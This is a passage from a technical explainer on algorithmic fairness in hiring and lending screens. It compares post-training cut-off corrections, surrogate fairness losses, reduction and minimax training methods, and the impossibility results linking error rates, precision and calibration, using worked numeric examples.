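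Their alternative to randomising is to collect more information where prediction is poor. A decision maker can ask more questions of everyone in the group that is harder to classify, or keep questioning each person until confidence in the prediction is high enough. They tested this on four datasets, including one for predicting poverty among 70,305 Mexican households. For the same average number of questions, collecting more information equalised error rates with substantially fewer errors than randomising did. When the budget is fixed, however, extra questions for one group mean fewer for the other.

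Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) favour lotteries for a different reason. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, they argue that when more people deserve a good than can have it, each should get a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. This argument doesn't justify the correction in the running example. All of Group A's advanced applicants, from the strongest to the weakest, have the same 79% chance of keeping their place, and the 100 qualified people whom the model rejected have no chance.

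Randomness also makes decisions hard to reproduce. Narla tested the version of Hardt and colleagues' method in Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit. The results changed between otherwise identical runs until Narla held constant a setting that controls the random numbers. An employer that didn't do this could give the same applicant a different answer if it ran the screen again.

One response is to convert the randomised rule into a fixed one. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that an earlier way of doing this typically gives similar people very different predictions. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) instead gives each person their most likely decision, which can reduce accuracy or leave a small gap. This works for that paper's classifier, which is already nearly fixed, but not in the running example, where rounding Group A's 79%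 up to 100% and Group B's 8.5% down to zero restores the original screen.

Tolerating a small gap is often better. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) extends the linear programme to let error rates differ by up to a chosen limit. In the paper's illustration, which uses scores, a limit of 5 percentage points removes the need to randomise. The limit helps less when only yes/no decisions are available. In the running example, it raises accuracy from 76% to 78%, but the employer still has to turn away 17% of Group A's advanced applicants at random, including about 67 qualified people.

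### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had used in a report on lending. The scores run from 300 to 850. A borrower counted as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The data cover Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers.

They imagined a lender that makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them do not default. This threshold matches the overall default rate of 18% at a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best interest rates. It makes lending to a defaulter 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid. They then found the most profitable cut-offs under each of five rules.

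| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | nothing; each group has its own most profitable cut-off | 100% |
| Race-blind | the same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | the same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | the same share of all borrowers qualifies | 69.8% |

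Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than comparable white borrowers. Demographic parity reversed this difference, while equal opportunity removed it at a cost of 7.2% of maximum profit, less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity.

Equalized odds cost the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and equalized odds kept the lender from using that extra accuracy. It also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan. The rule needed two cut-offs for each group, with random decisions for applicants who scored between them.

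The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages, because the profits come from a simple model of a lender's costs, not from a lender's financial records. The outcome is default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan (about 18% against 2% at a score of 620). Hardt and colleagues chose it because a higher default rate better illustrates the difference between the two criteria. Equalized odds could be much cheaper for an employer with different costs or a score equally accurate for every group.

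### How close the correction comes to the best fair rule

The correction can only be as good as the score it starts from. The ideal score is the true probability of being qualified, given the applicant's features and group. Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting the ideal score gives the best possible rule that satisfies equalized odds, so training with fairness in mind could not improve on it. For any other score, they prove that

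expected loss of the corrected rule ≤ expected loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × *d*,

where *d* measures how far the score is from the ideal one. To find *d*, take the qualified or unqualified members of one group and compare the share above some cut-off under the two scores. The largest difference, over every group, outcome and cut-off, is *d*. If *d* is 0.02, the corrected rule's error rate is at most 5.7 percentage points higher than the best fair rule's. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

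This guarantee compares the corrected rule only with other fair rules that use the same features, so if those features are poor, even the best fair rule may be poor. An employer also can't calculate *d* without knowing the ideal score. Hardt and colleagues recommend the correction only when the decision maker can no longer invest in better features or more data.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) how badly the correction can perform when the model discards useful information. In a version of their example, half of all applicants are qualified. Group membership correctly predicts whether an applicant is qualified 95% of the time, and a test result does so 90% of the time in each group. A model trained only to minimise wrong yes/no decisions uses only group membership and ignores the test, because group membership is the more accurate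 predictor.

A derived predictor can then use only the group. To equalise the error rates, it must give everyone the same chance of selection, so it is wrong half the time. Yet a rule that used the test alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 10% of the time. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, a designer has to consider fairness during training.

The example doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues' theorem, because the model's yes/no output is far from the ideal score. A model that estimated probabilities would use both group and test result. In the group that is mostly qualified, it would score people at 0.99 if they passed the test and 0.68 if they failed. In the other group, the scores would be 0.32 and 0.01. Cut-offs of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would advance exactly the people who passed, which is the best fair rule.

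Asking for probabilities isn't always enough. Woodworth and colleagues' second example trains a model to estimate probabilities but restricts it, for instance to very few features. The model again keeps group membership and drops the test, and no later correction can recover the test result. An employer that wants to correct a screen afterwards should therefore ask the vendor for scores from a model that uses all the relevant features. Group membership rarely predicts job performance better than any test does, and Cruz and Hardt found no sign of this problem when they compared the correction with training-time methods on large tables of census data.

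### Setting and changing the cut-offs

Even a good correction can fail if the employer chooses the cut-offs on the wrong data. Narla found that correcting for equalized odds reduced the measured gap in 15 of 21 combinations of model and evaluation and increased it in the other six. Five of the 15 reductions came from the same law-school data, and very small groups distorted some of the other results.

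Some failures arose because the tool set its cut-offs on the same records that had trained the model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can fit those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. When Narla equalised selection rates on a small set of student results, the random forest's gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. With cut-offs chosen on records held back from training, the gap fell to 0.007. The other two types of model improved less with held-back records, so the best choice of records for setting cut-offs depends on how closely the model fits its training data.

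An employer can also change the cut-offs later without retraining, and Sakata and Fukuchi's training method reduces the accuracy lost through such changes. It relies on the fairest cut-off, which closes the gap completely. If many people have probabilities close to this cut-off, relaxing the fairness limit slightly recovers more accuracy, because their decisions change first and each of those changes adds the most accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to transform its inputs so that probabilities between the ordinary cut-off and the fairest one move towards the fairest one. A second term in the training objective keeps the predictions accurate.

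Each model was trained once, tested at ten fairness settings, and compared with an ordinary model whose cut-offs were adjusted in the same way. A summary score for the whole trade-off, where higher is better, rose from 0.73 for the ordinary model to 0.82 on one set of face photographs, and from 0.82 to 0.86 on another. On income data and COMPAS, the improvements were small relative to the variation between runs. The method does not yet cover equalized odds.

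## Training a model on a fairness loss

Changing the cut-offs doesn't change the ranking within each group, and it requires the employer to know each applicant's group when it decides. Training on a fairness loss avoids both limits. It adds the error-rate gap to the training objective, which can change the rankings, and the employer needs group data only for past applicants.

Most models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. This doesn't work for error rates, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a small change moves a qualified applicant's score from 0.43 to 0.44 and the cut-off is 0.5, the decision stays the same, and so does the false-negative rate. The rate changes only when a qualified applicant's score crosses the cut-off,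 and then it jumps, by 0.4 percentage points in Group B.

Accuracy has the same problem, so models usually train on a surrogate such as log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. A fairness loss needs a second surrogate for the error-rate gap. Song and colleagues note that mixed-integer programming can work on the counts directly but is too slow for large datasets.

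### Covariance and soft rates

Zafar and colleagues' substitute uses the distance between an applicant's score and the cut-off. In a linear model, the score *t* is a weighted sum of the features, and the screen advances anyone with *t* above zero. To equalise selection rates, they limit the covariance between score and group,

(1/*n*) Σ (*zᵢ* − average *z*) × *tᵢ*,

where *zᵢ* is 1 for Group A and 0 for Group B. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that this is proportional to the difference between the groups' average scores. It is also linear in the model's parameters, so logistic regression with this constraint is still a convex problem, in which gradient methods can't get stuck at a false minimum.

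For false-negative rates, Zafar and colleagues replace *tᵢ* with min(0, *tᵢ*) for qualified applicants and with zero for everyone else. Only qualified applicants whom the screen rejects count, each in proportion to how far they fall below the cut-off. This version is not convex, so they solve a series of convex approximations to it.

Soft rates use predicted probabilities instead of distances. The soft true-positive rate of a group is the average probability that the model gives to its qualified members, and the soft false-positive rate is the same average for its unqualified members. A qualified applicant with a probability of 0.45 counts as 0.45 of an advanced person, so raising that probability slightly raises the rate slightly, and the gradient is no longer zero. One training step for equalized odds looks like this:

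```
SOFT-RATE STEP  (batch of past applicants, penalty weight λ, step size η)

s[i] = predicted probability of being qualified, for each applicant i
loss = average log loss over the batch
for each outcome y in {qualified, unqualified}:
    rate_A = average of s[i] over Group A applicants with outcome y
    rate_B = average of s[i] over Group B applicants with outcome y
    loss = loss + λ × |rate_A − rate_B|
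parameters = parameters − η × gradient of loss
```

For equal opportunity, the loop covers only qualified applicants. The method works for any model that trains by gradient descent, including a neural network.

### How a surrogate can hide a gap

Both substitutes can report a small gap when the true one is large. Suppose each group has five qualified applicants with these scores:

- Group A: 1, 1, 1, 1, −2
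- Group B: 4, 1, 1, −2, −2

The screen advances four of the five in Group A and three of the five in Group B, so the true-positive rates are 80% and 60%, as in the running example. The next table shows the values different surrogates give. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−*t*), turns a score *t* into a probability, and the steep sigmoid multiplies the score by 5 first.

| Surrogate | Group A | Group B | Reported gap |
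|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (linear) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average sigmoid (soft rate) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 7 points |
| Average steep sigmoid | 0.79 | 0.60 | 20 points |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The average scores are equal because one applicant in Group B has a score of 4, which offsets an extra rejection. The soft rate is less sensitive to this applicant because a probability can't exceed 1, but it still misses most of the gap, and with other probabilities it can miss all of it. If the probabilities were 0.55 four times and 0.2 once in Group A, and 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 in Group B, both soft rates would be 0.48 and the true gap would still be 20 points.

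Yao and colleagues call the difference between the reported gap and the true one the "surrogate-fairness gap", and attribute much of it to points far from the cut-off. When they trained logistic models on three standard datasets, such points made up 7.6% of an income dataset, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of a bank's marketing records. Nearly all were on the positive side, so their effects don't cancel out. A few extreme scores also make the linear surrogate vary more from one sample to the next.

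Their remedy is the steep sigmoid, with an adjustable multiplier *w*. A larger *w* makes the surrogate closer to a count but brings back the original problem. With *w* at 5, the gradient for an applicant with a score of −2 is about 460 times smaller than with *w* at 1, so the penalty has almost no effect on clear rejections. A moderate *w* trades some accuracy in measuring the gap for the ability to reduce it.

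If the steep sigmoid gives every applicant a value within γ of 0 or 1, a reported gap of at most ε guarantees a true gap of at most ε + 2γ. Yao and colleagues give a tighter limit, ε/2 + γ, but it holds only for a surrogate that runs from −1 to 1. It can fail for a sigmoid so steep that γ is nearly zero, because the true gap is then nearly equal to the reported one, not half of it.

In their experiments with linear classifiers, the steep sigmoid produced smaller gaps in selection rates than the unbounded surrogates, with similar accuracy and less variation between runs. They also tried multiplying one group's surrogate by a factor updated after each round of training, so that the reported gap would match the true one. This helped the unbounded surrogates but sometimes made the sigmoids slightly less fair. They mainly tested demographic parity, so the results are only indirect evidence about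 error rates.

### When the surrogates lead to the right decisions

If the employer has already chosen λ, the surrogates are useful when minimising them leads to the same decisions as minimising the error rate plus λ times the gap, even if they don't measure the gap accurately. Song and colleagues worked out when the decisions match for demographic parity and equal opportunity.

Their conditions concern the slopes of the surrogates at the cut-off, where *t* is zero. Raising a borderline applicant's score slightly changes both the accuracy surrogate and the fairness surrogate, and the two changes must be in the same proportion as the real effects of advancing that person. For an equal-opportunity penalty with log loss, a suitable objective is

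average log loss + λ × ½ × (average score of qualified people in A − average score of qualified people in B).

Take a Group B applicant with probability *p* of being qualified. Multiplying the objective by the 2,000 applicants, as before, the log loss has slope sigmoid(*t*) − *p*, and the penalty has slope −4λ*p*, because Group B has 250 qualified members. The objective is lowest where these add up to zero, which gives

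sigmoid(*t*) = *p*(1 + 4λ).

The screen advances the applicant if this is above 0.5, which means *p* > 1/(2 + 8λ). For Group A, the same steps give *p* > 1/(2 − 4λ). These are the optimal cut-offs from the section on adding the gap to the accuracy objective. The ½ is needed because the slope of the log loss at the cut-off is half the difference in expected mistakes between advancing and rejecting. Without it, the model would behave as if λ were twice as large.

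The formula also shows why λ has a ceiling. A sigmoid is always below 1, so *p*(1 + 4λ) must be below 1 as well. With λ at 0.044, this fails for any Group B applicant whose chance of being qualified is above 85%. Raising that applicant's score then reduces the penalty term by more than it increases the log loss, so the objective keeps falling without ever reaching a minimum. In a linear model, raising a few strong applicants' scores without limit changes everyone else's scores too. The ceiling depends on the most extreme applicant in the data. If someone in Group B had a 99% chance of being qualified, the ceiling would be about 0.0025.

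Song and colleagues checked three common accuracy losses. The table gives each loss for a qualified applicant, leaving out any cost weights.

| Accuracy loss | Formula | Leads to the optimal decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (log loss) | log(1 + e^−*t*) | Yes, if λ is below a ceiling |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − *t*) | Yes, if λ is below a ceiling |
| Exponential | e^−*t* | Yes, with no ceiling |

The exponential loss has no ceiling because it grows faster than any linear penalty. The results apply to pairs of losses, so an employer can't assume that one of these losses will work with every fairness term.

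If training stops short of the surrogate's minimum, the resulting loss in the true objective is also bounded. With the hinge loss and equal costs, a model whose surrogate objective is 0.02 above its minimum has a true objective at most 0.02 above the best possible. With log loss, the limit is the square root of half that gap, or 0.10. In a simulation with a ceiling of 1.18, the loss from using the surrogates stayed small below the ceiling and rose steeply above it.

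These results assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, and they don't cover equalized odds. They are consistent with Yao and colleagues' criticism of linear surrogates, because a linear fairness term can lead to the best decisions for a given λ even when its value is a poor measure of the gap. An employer can therefore train with it, but should choose λ by counting errors, not by checking whether the surrogate reaches zero.

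### Reducing the problem to reweighted training

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the true gap during training. It turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems, each of which uses a standard learning method on the same applicants with different weights. After each round, the algorithm counts the errors and changes the weights.

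The penalty on the gap determines the weight of each error. If μ is the current penalty per unit of gap, rejecting a qualified applicant has a weight of 1 − 4μ in Group A and 1 + 8μ in Group B, and advancing an unqualified applicant has a weight of 1. One penalty rate applies when the gap favours Group A and another when it favours Group B. In this simplified round for equal opportunity, *n* is the number of applicants, *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers qualified in each group, and ε is the largest gap the employer will accept.

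```
REDUCTION ROUND  (prices μ_plus and μ_minus, tolerance ε, step size η)

μ = μ_plus − μ_minus
weight of each unqualified applicant       = 1
weight of each qualified Group A applicant = 1 − μ × n / n_A
weight of each qualified Group B applicant = 1 + μ × n / n_B
if a weight is negative: switch the label and drop the minus sign
h = model that the ordinary learner trains on the weighted data
gap = TPR_A(h) − TPR_B(h)
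μ_plus  = max(0, μ_plus  + η × ( gap − ε))
μ_minus = max(0, μ_minus + η × (−gap − ε))
store h
```

Both multipliers start at zero, so the first round produces the original screen, with a gap of 0.20. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.5, μ_plus then rises to 0.075. In the second round, rejecting a qualified applicant has a weight of 0.70 in Group A and 1.60 in Group B, which moves the ideal cut-offs to 0.59 and 0.38. If this overshoots, μ_plus falls again. Agarwal and colleagues update the multipliers by multiplication instead of addition, but the principle is the same.

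The penalty weights usually go up and down around the right values, so there may be no round that produces a satisfactory model. The final screen therefore picks one of the stored models at random for each applicant, so the objections to deciding by lottery apply here too. The method also takes many rounds of training, and its guarantee depends on the learner finding the best model in every round. Learners for yes/no decisions don't always find it, because they usually minimise a surrogate loss.

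Weights can also become negative. If μ reaches 0.3, the weight for qualified applicants in Group A is −0.2, so rejecting them lowers the objective. With a convex loss such as squared error, a negative weight can make the problem non-convex. For yes/no decisions, switching the label and making the weight positive avoids this, because a weight of −0.2 for rejecting someone has the same effect on the best decision as a weight of 0.2 for advancing them. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes another solution, which Agarwal and colleagues used, in which two linear regressions each predict the loss from one of the decisions and the screen picks the decision with the lower predicted loss.

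### Minimising the worst group's error

Diana and colleagues avoid negative weights by changing the goal. They minimise the highest error rate of any group instead of the gap. Their algorithm is a game between a learner and a regulator. It starts with each group's weight equal to its share of the data, then repeats two steps:

1. The learner trains the model that minimises the weighted sum of the groups' error rates.
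2. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's error rate), so the groups with the most errors gain weight.

The final screen again picks at random from all the models. The algorithm needs ln(*K*)/(2ε²) rounds to come within ε of the lowest possible worst-group error, where *K* is the number of groups. For four groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds. Groups can overlap, so the same run can protect women, Black applicants and Black women. The model also doesn't need data on an applicant's group to make a decision.

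This exact version is useless for false negatives alone. A screen that advances everyone has a false-negative rate of zero in every group, so it always wins. Likewise, a screen that rejects everyone has no false positives. Diana and colleagues therefore minimise the overall error rate while keeping every group's false-negative or false-positive rate below a cap, γ. For false negatives, the learner gives each qualified applicant in group *k* a weight of

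1/*n* + λ*ₖ*/(number of qualified applicants in the group).

The regulator raises λ*ₖ* when the group's rate is above the cap and lowers it when the rate is below, but never to less than zero.

With γ at 25%, the cap is equivalent to the 75% minimum from the discussion of levelling down. To meet it in the running example, the screen has to advance about 95 more people from Group B, starting with those most likely to be qualified. This lowers accuracy from 82% to about 81%.

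Diana and colleagues capped each group's false-positive rate on COMPAS. The most accurate model's highest group false-positive rate was about 37%. A cap of 5% was achievable with an overall error rate of 39%, and a cap of zero raised the overall error rate to 44%. However, the theoretical guarantee for capped training is weak, because it requires about 250 billion rounds for four groups and a margin of one percentage point.

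They also compared the uncapped version with Agarwal and colleagues' method, which they used to equalise overall error rates by race and sex on COMPAS. Every group was worse off under the equal-error model, with error rates between 38% and 39%, compared with about 29.5% to 32.5% under the minimax model. Both methods used the same type of model, which makes the comparison fairer, but the figures are total error rates on the training data. They clearly illustrate levelling down, but don't show how equal opportunity would compare with a cap on false negatives.

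### Penalties that leave the frontier

A fairness penalty can make one group worse off without helping another, even before it forces the groups' error rates to be equal. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, trained logistic models on three samples of US employment data, with men and women as the groups, and gradually increased the weight on a fairness penalty. In all three samples, the models moved well away from the frontier of group losses, meaning that other models had a lower loss for one sex and no higher loss for the other. The penalty was for individual fairness, which asks for similar treatment of similar people, so the effect may differ in size for a penalty on error-rate gaps.

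Tanji and colleagues propose a method with two levels, called BADR. The lower level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' losses, which keeps it on the frontier. The upper level adjusts the weights to reduce whatever fairness score the employer has chosen. Running the lower level to completion for every set of weights would be slow, so each pass makes three small updates:

- it moves the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss;
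- it updates an estimate of how the fairness score would respond to a change in the weights;
- it moves the weights in the direction that should lower the fairness score.

If the group losses are strongly convex, the solution is on the frontier. In tests with seven fairness scores, BADR did better on the chosen score than other methods that stay on the frontier, including minimax training. Tanji and colleagues also state that minimax solutions are on the frontier whenever the group losses are convex. That claim needs a further condition, because several models can share the same worst-group loss. For example, if Group B's loss can't be reduced, a model could be needlessly bad for Group A and still be minimax, as long as A's loss does not exceed B's.

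BADR has a serious limit for equal opportunity because it can change how much each group counts, but not how much false negatives count relative to false positives. If the model has separate parameters for each group, changing the group weights has no effect, since the best model for Group B is the same whatever its weight. The frontier also treats all of a group's losses alike, so if those losses are error rates, the equalised screen from the running example is off the frontier, even though its lower false-negative rate for Group B may be what the employer wants.

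### Fairness layers

A penalty discourages a gap but doesn't rule it out. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer to a neural network that replaces the scores for a batch of people with the closest set of scores that satisfies a fairness constraint. The layer is differentiable almost everywhere, so the rest of the network can learn to work with it, which it can't do with a correction that the employer applies after training.

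Suppose a batch contains 500 qualified applicants from Group A with an average score of 0.70 and 250 from Group B with an average of 0.55. If the layer measures closeness by the sum of squared changes, and no score reaches 0 or 1, it lowers each qualified Group A applicant's score by 0.05 and raises each qualified Group B applicant's by 0.10, so both averages become 0.65. Group B's scores change more because there are fewer of them.

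The guarantee applies to average scores, so, as with soft rates, the true error rates can still differ once the employer applies a cut-off of 0.5. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are only a proxy in classification, though they can be exact when the score itself is what matters.

Equalized odds also creates a problem at deployment, because the layer must compare the average scores of qualified people, and nobody knows which new applicants are qualified. An employer could use predicted outcomes instead, but would lose the guarantee. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it requires only each applicant's group.

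Satisfying the constraint in every batch doesn't ensure that it holds overall. Suppose the average score is 0.8 for both groups in one batch and 0.4 for both in another. If 80% of Group A is in the first batch and 80% of Group B is in the second, the overall averages are 0.72 for Group A and 0.48 for Group B. Troxell and colleagues show that this can't happen if every batch has the same mix of groups.

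Small batches may not allow that, and a strict constraint on a handful of people would distort their scores. For small batches, the layer instead uses a penalty that rises after a batch with too large a gap and falls after one with a small gap. Over many batches, this brings the average gap, weighted by batch size, down to the chosen limit. This average matches the overall gap only if the mix of groups is stable.

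### Noise, overfitting and the choice of λ

Soft-rate penalties are also noisy in small batches. A batch of 64 people from the running example would contain about 16 qualified applicants from Group A and eight from Group B. If their predicted probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.25, the gap in such a batch would be about 9 points on average, even if the groups' true soft rates were equal.

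This problem is much worse for rarer groups. In Song and colleagues' credit data, about 220 of the 150,000 borrowers were both under 25 and in default, so only about one in 11 batches of 64 would include any of them. The usual remedies are larger batches, batches with a fixed number from each group and outcome, or a running average of the rates over several batches. Yao and colleagues found that balancing group sizes before training reduced the gap in selection rates, although accuracy sometimes fell.

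A gap can also reappear on new applicants. If a flexible model fits its training data perfectly, its false-negative rate on that data is zero in both groups. A penalty on the measured gap then has no effect, however large the gap will be for new applicants. Diana and colleagues prove that the difference between a group's training error and its true error depends on the group's size, so training error is least reliable for the smallest group. In their test on internet traffic, the highest group error rose from 0.22% in training to 0.29% on held-out data, where a different group had the highest error. The employer should therefore measure the gap on held-out data, as when setting cut-offs.

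The same held-out data should determine λ, because a value that works for one surrogate may be wrong for another. Song and colleagues' hinge-loss model nearly closed the gap between younger and older borrowers with λ at 0.9. In the same test with log loss, the gap nearly closed at 0.4, and higher values noticeably increased the cost of errors. An employer that switched losses without changing λ could lose accuracy and reopen the gap in the other direction.

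### Which approach works best

The strongest evidence favours the simplest approach, which is to train an accurate model and then set cut-offs for each group. Cruz and Hardt evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets and found that this approach matched or beat every other method they could feasibly test, at every level of fairness.

Many earlier papers reported that their training methods beat this correction. Cruz and Hardt attribute those results to two mistakes. Some studies compared methods that started from different models, so a fair neural network might beat a corrected logistic regression just because neural networks predicted better on that dataset. Others compared methods that left different gaps. In the running example, accuracy is 81.1% when the two gaps add up to 0.10 and 80% when they are zero, so a method that leaves gaps totaling 0.10 would appear better than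 a correction that closes them.

To avoid both mistakes, they reversed the correction, a step they call "unprocessing". They gave each model trained with a fairness constraint the group-specific cut-offs that maximised its accuracy. This showed roughly how accurate the underlying model was without the constraint, so they could compare methods on equal terms.

Later papers have reported better results for particular training methods, but on narrower tests. Sakata and Fukuchi's clear gains were on face photographs and for demographic parity. Troxell and colleagues report that their layer outperformed both penalties and post-training corrections. Neither result overturns Cruz and Hardt's finding for error rates on tabular data, which most hiring screens use.

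The winning method uses group membership to make decisions, so an employer that can't do that needs a different one. Such an employer could use a reduction, a soft-rate penalty or a cap on each group's false-negative rate, none of which needs the applicant's group after training. The reduction and the cap set their weights by counting actual errors, so they are less likely than the soft-rate penalty to make a large gap look small. The cap also avoids levelling down.

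## What equal error rates conflict with

The equalised screen satisfies equalized odds, with both error rates at 20% in each group, but its precision is 80% in Group A (400 of the 500 people it advances are qualified) and 57% in Group B (200 of 350). A better training method would not have avoided this gap, because when base rates differ, any screen that has equal error rates and advances some qualified and some unqualified people must have different precision in each group.

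### Equal precision

In a group with base rate *p*, the share of applicants who are both qualified and advanced is *p* × (1 − FNR). The share who are unqualified and advanced is (1 − *p*) × FPR. Dividing the unqualified share by the qualified one gives

(1 − precision) ÷ precision = (1 − *p*) × FPR ÷ [*p* × (1 − FNR)].

Solving for the false-positive rate produces the identity that Alexandra Chouldechova set out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

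FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR).

The original screen's figures confirm it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 500/500 = 1 | 250/750 = 0.33 |
| (1 − precision)/precision | 100/400 = 0.25 | 60/150 = 0.40 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Product, which is the FPR | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is three times as large in Group A as in Group B, and no screen can change it because it depends on who applies. If the groups had the same precision and the same false-negative rate, Group A's false-positive rate would therefore have to be three times Group B's. Equal error rates instead require the odds that an advanced applicant is qualified to be three times as high in Group A. In the equalised screen, those odds are 4 to 1 in Group A and 4 to 3 in Group B.

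COMPAS was in this position, with similar precision but different base rates. Some critics said that ProPublica's cut-off for "higher risk" was too low, but Chouldechova found that large gaps remained at a much higher one. She also considered what would happen if a court gave everyone rated higher risk a longer penalty. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference between the groups would be the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If the extra penalty were a year, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not.

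*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) observes that precision tends to affect what the decision maker does next, while error rates tend to affect what applicants do. An interviewer who knew the equalised screen's precision for each group would have a reason to be more sceptical of candidates from Group B. Someone deciding whether to train for the job would consider how much being qualified improves their chances of passing. Under the original screen, being qualified raises those chances by 60 percentage points in Group A (from 20% to 80%) but only 52 in Group B (from 8% to 60%). Under the equalised screen, it raises them by 60 points in both groups.

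### Equal meaning of scores

Many screens give employers a score as well as a decision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
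- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are versions of equal false-negative and false-positive rates for scores. Calibration matters because without it, an employer would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The reason is short enough to check in the running example. Let *s*₁ be the average score of qualified people and *s*₀ the average score of unqualified people. The balance conditions make these two numbers the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

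0.50*s*₁ + 0.50*s*₀ = 0.50 in Group A, and

0.25*s*₁ + 0.75*s*₀ = 0.25 in Group B.

The only solution is *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₀ = 0. This requires perfect prediction, with every qualified applicant scoring 1 and every unqualified applicant scoring 0. The solution is the same for any two different base rates.

The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to human judgement. If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but such scores would not help choose between applicants.

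### Any two of three criteria

Smola and Smola use the same kind of averaging to derive a broader result, that any two of the following three properties of a score conflict when base rates differ. Equal selection means that scores have the same distribution in both groups, so selection rates match at every cut-off. Equal error rates means that false-positive and false-negative rates match at every cut-off. Equal meaning requires that, among people with any given score, the same share is qualified in both groups.

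| Pair | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Equal selection and equal error rates | Only scores unrelated to being qualified |
| Equal error rates and equal meaning | Only scores that identify qualified people perfectly |
| Equal selection and equal meaning | None |

For equal selection and equal error rates, the proof starts from a group's selection rate, which is FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR). If the error rates match, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

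selection gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR).

In the equalised screen, the gap between the selection rates of 50% and 35% is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. Equal selection rates would require the true-positive and false-positive rates to be equal, so the screen would advance qualified and unqualified people equally often. Since this holds at every cut-off, the score couldn't contain any information about who is qualified.

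If scores have both equal error rates and equal meaning across groups, we can replace each person's score with the share of people with that score who are qualified. Equal meaning makes the new scores calibrated in both groups, and equal error rates make them balanced. The two equations above then apply, and only perfect prediction satisfies them.

Equal selection and equal meaning conflict most directly. If scores had the same distribution in both groups and a given score meant the same thing in each, the groups would have the same base rate, but their base rates are 50% and 25%.

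Equal meaning requires more than equal precision, because the people rejected must also be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. Suppose a screen advances 210 of 1,000 people from each group, and 150 of those 210 are qualified. Selection rates and precision are then equal, but 44% of the people rejected from Group A are qualified (350 of 790), compared with 13% from Group B (100 of 790).

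Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion about equal selection and equal error rates, and illustrate it with an imaginary bank. In their example, 33% of older mortgage applicants and 10% of younger ones would repay on time. In each group, the bank's model preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, and therefore 30% of the group overall. The model satisfies both criteria but does no better than random selection.

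Many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because it does not require true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues sensibly recommend checking base rates before relying on it, but estimating a base rate requires true outcomes. An organisation that chose demographic parity because it had no reliable outcome labels can't easily follow this advice.

### A minimum error rate

Smola and Smola also calculate how many mistakes a screen must make if it has equal error rates but a selection gap smaller than the base-rate gap:

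error rate ≥ min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × (1 − selection gap ÷ base-rate gap),

where *p* is now the base rate of all applicants together, 37.5% in the running example. The equalised screen has a selection gap of 15 points, so its error rate must be at least 0.375 × (1 − 0.15/0.25) = 15%. Its actual error rate is 20%. A screen with the same selection gap would reach the minimum if it advanced 60% of qualified people in each group and no one else.

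The minimum rises as the employer narrows the selection gap.

| Selection gap, with equal error rates | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 points | 0% |
| 15 points | 15% |
| 10 points | 22.5% |
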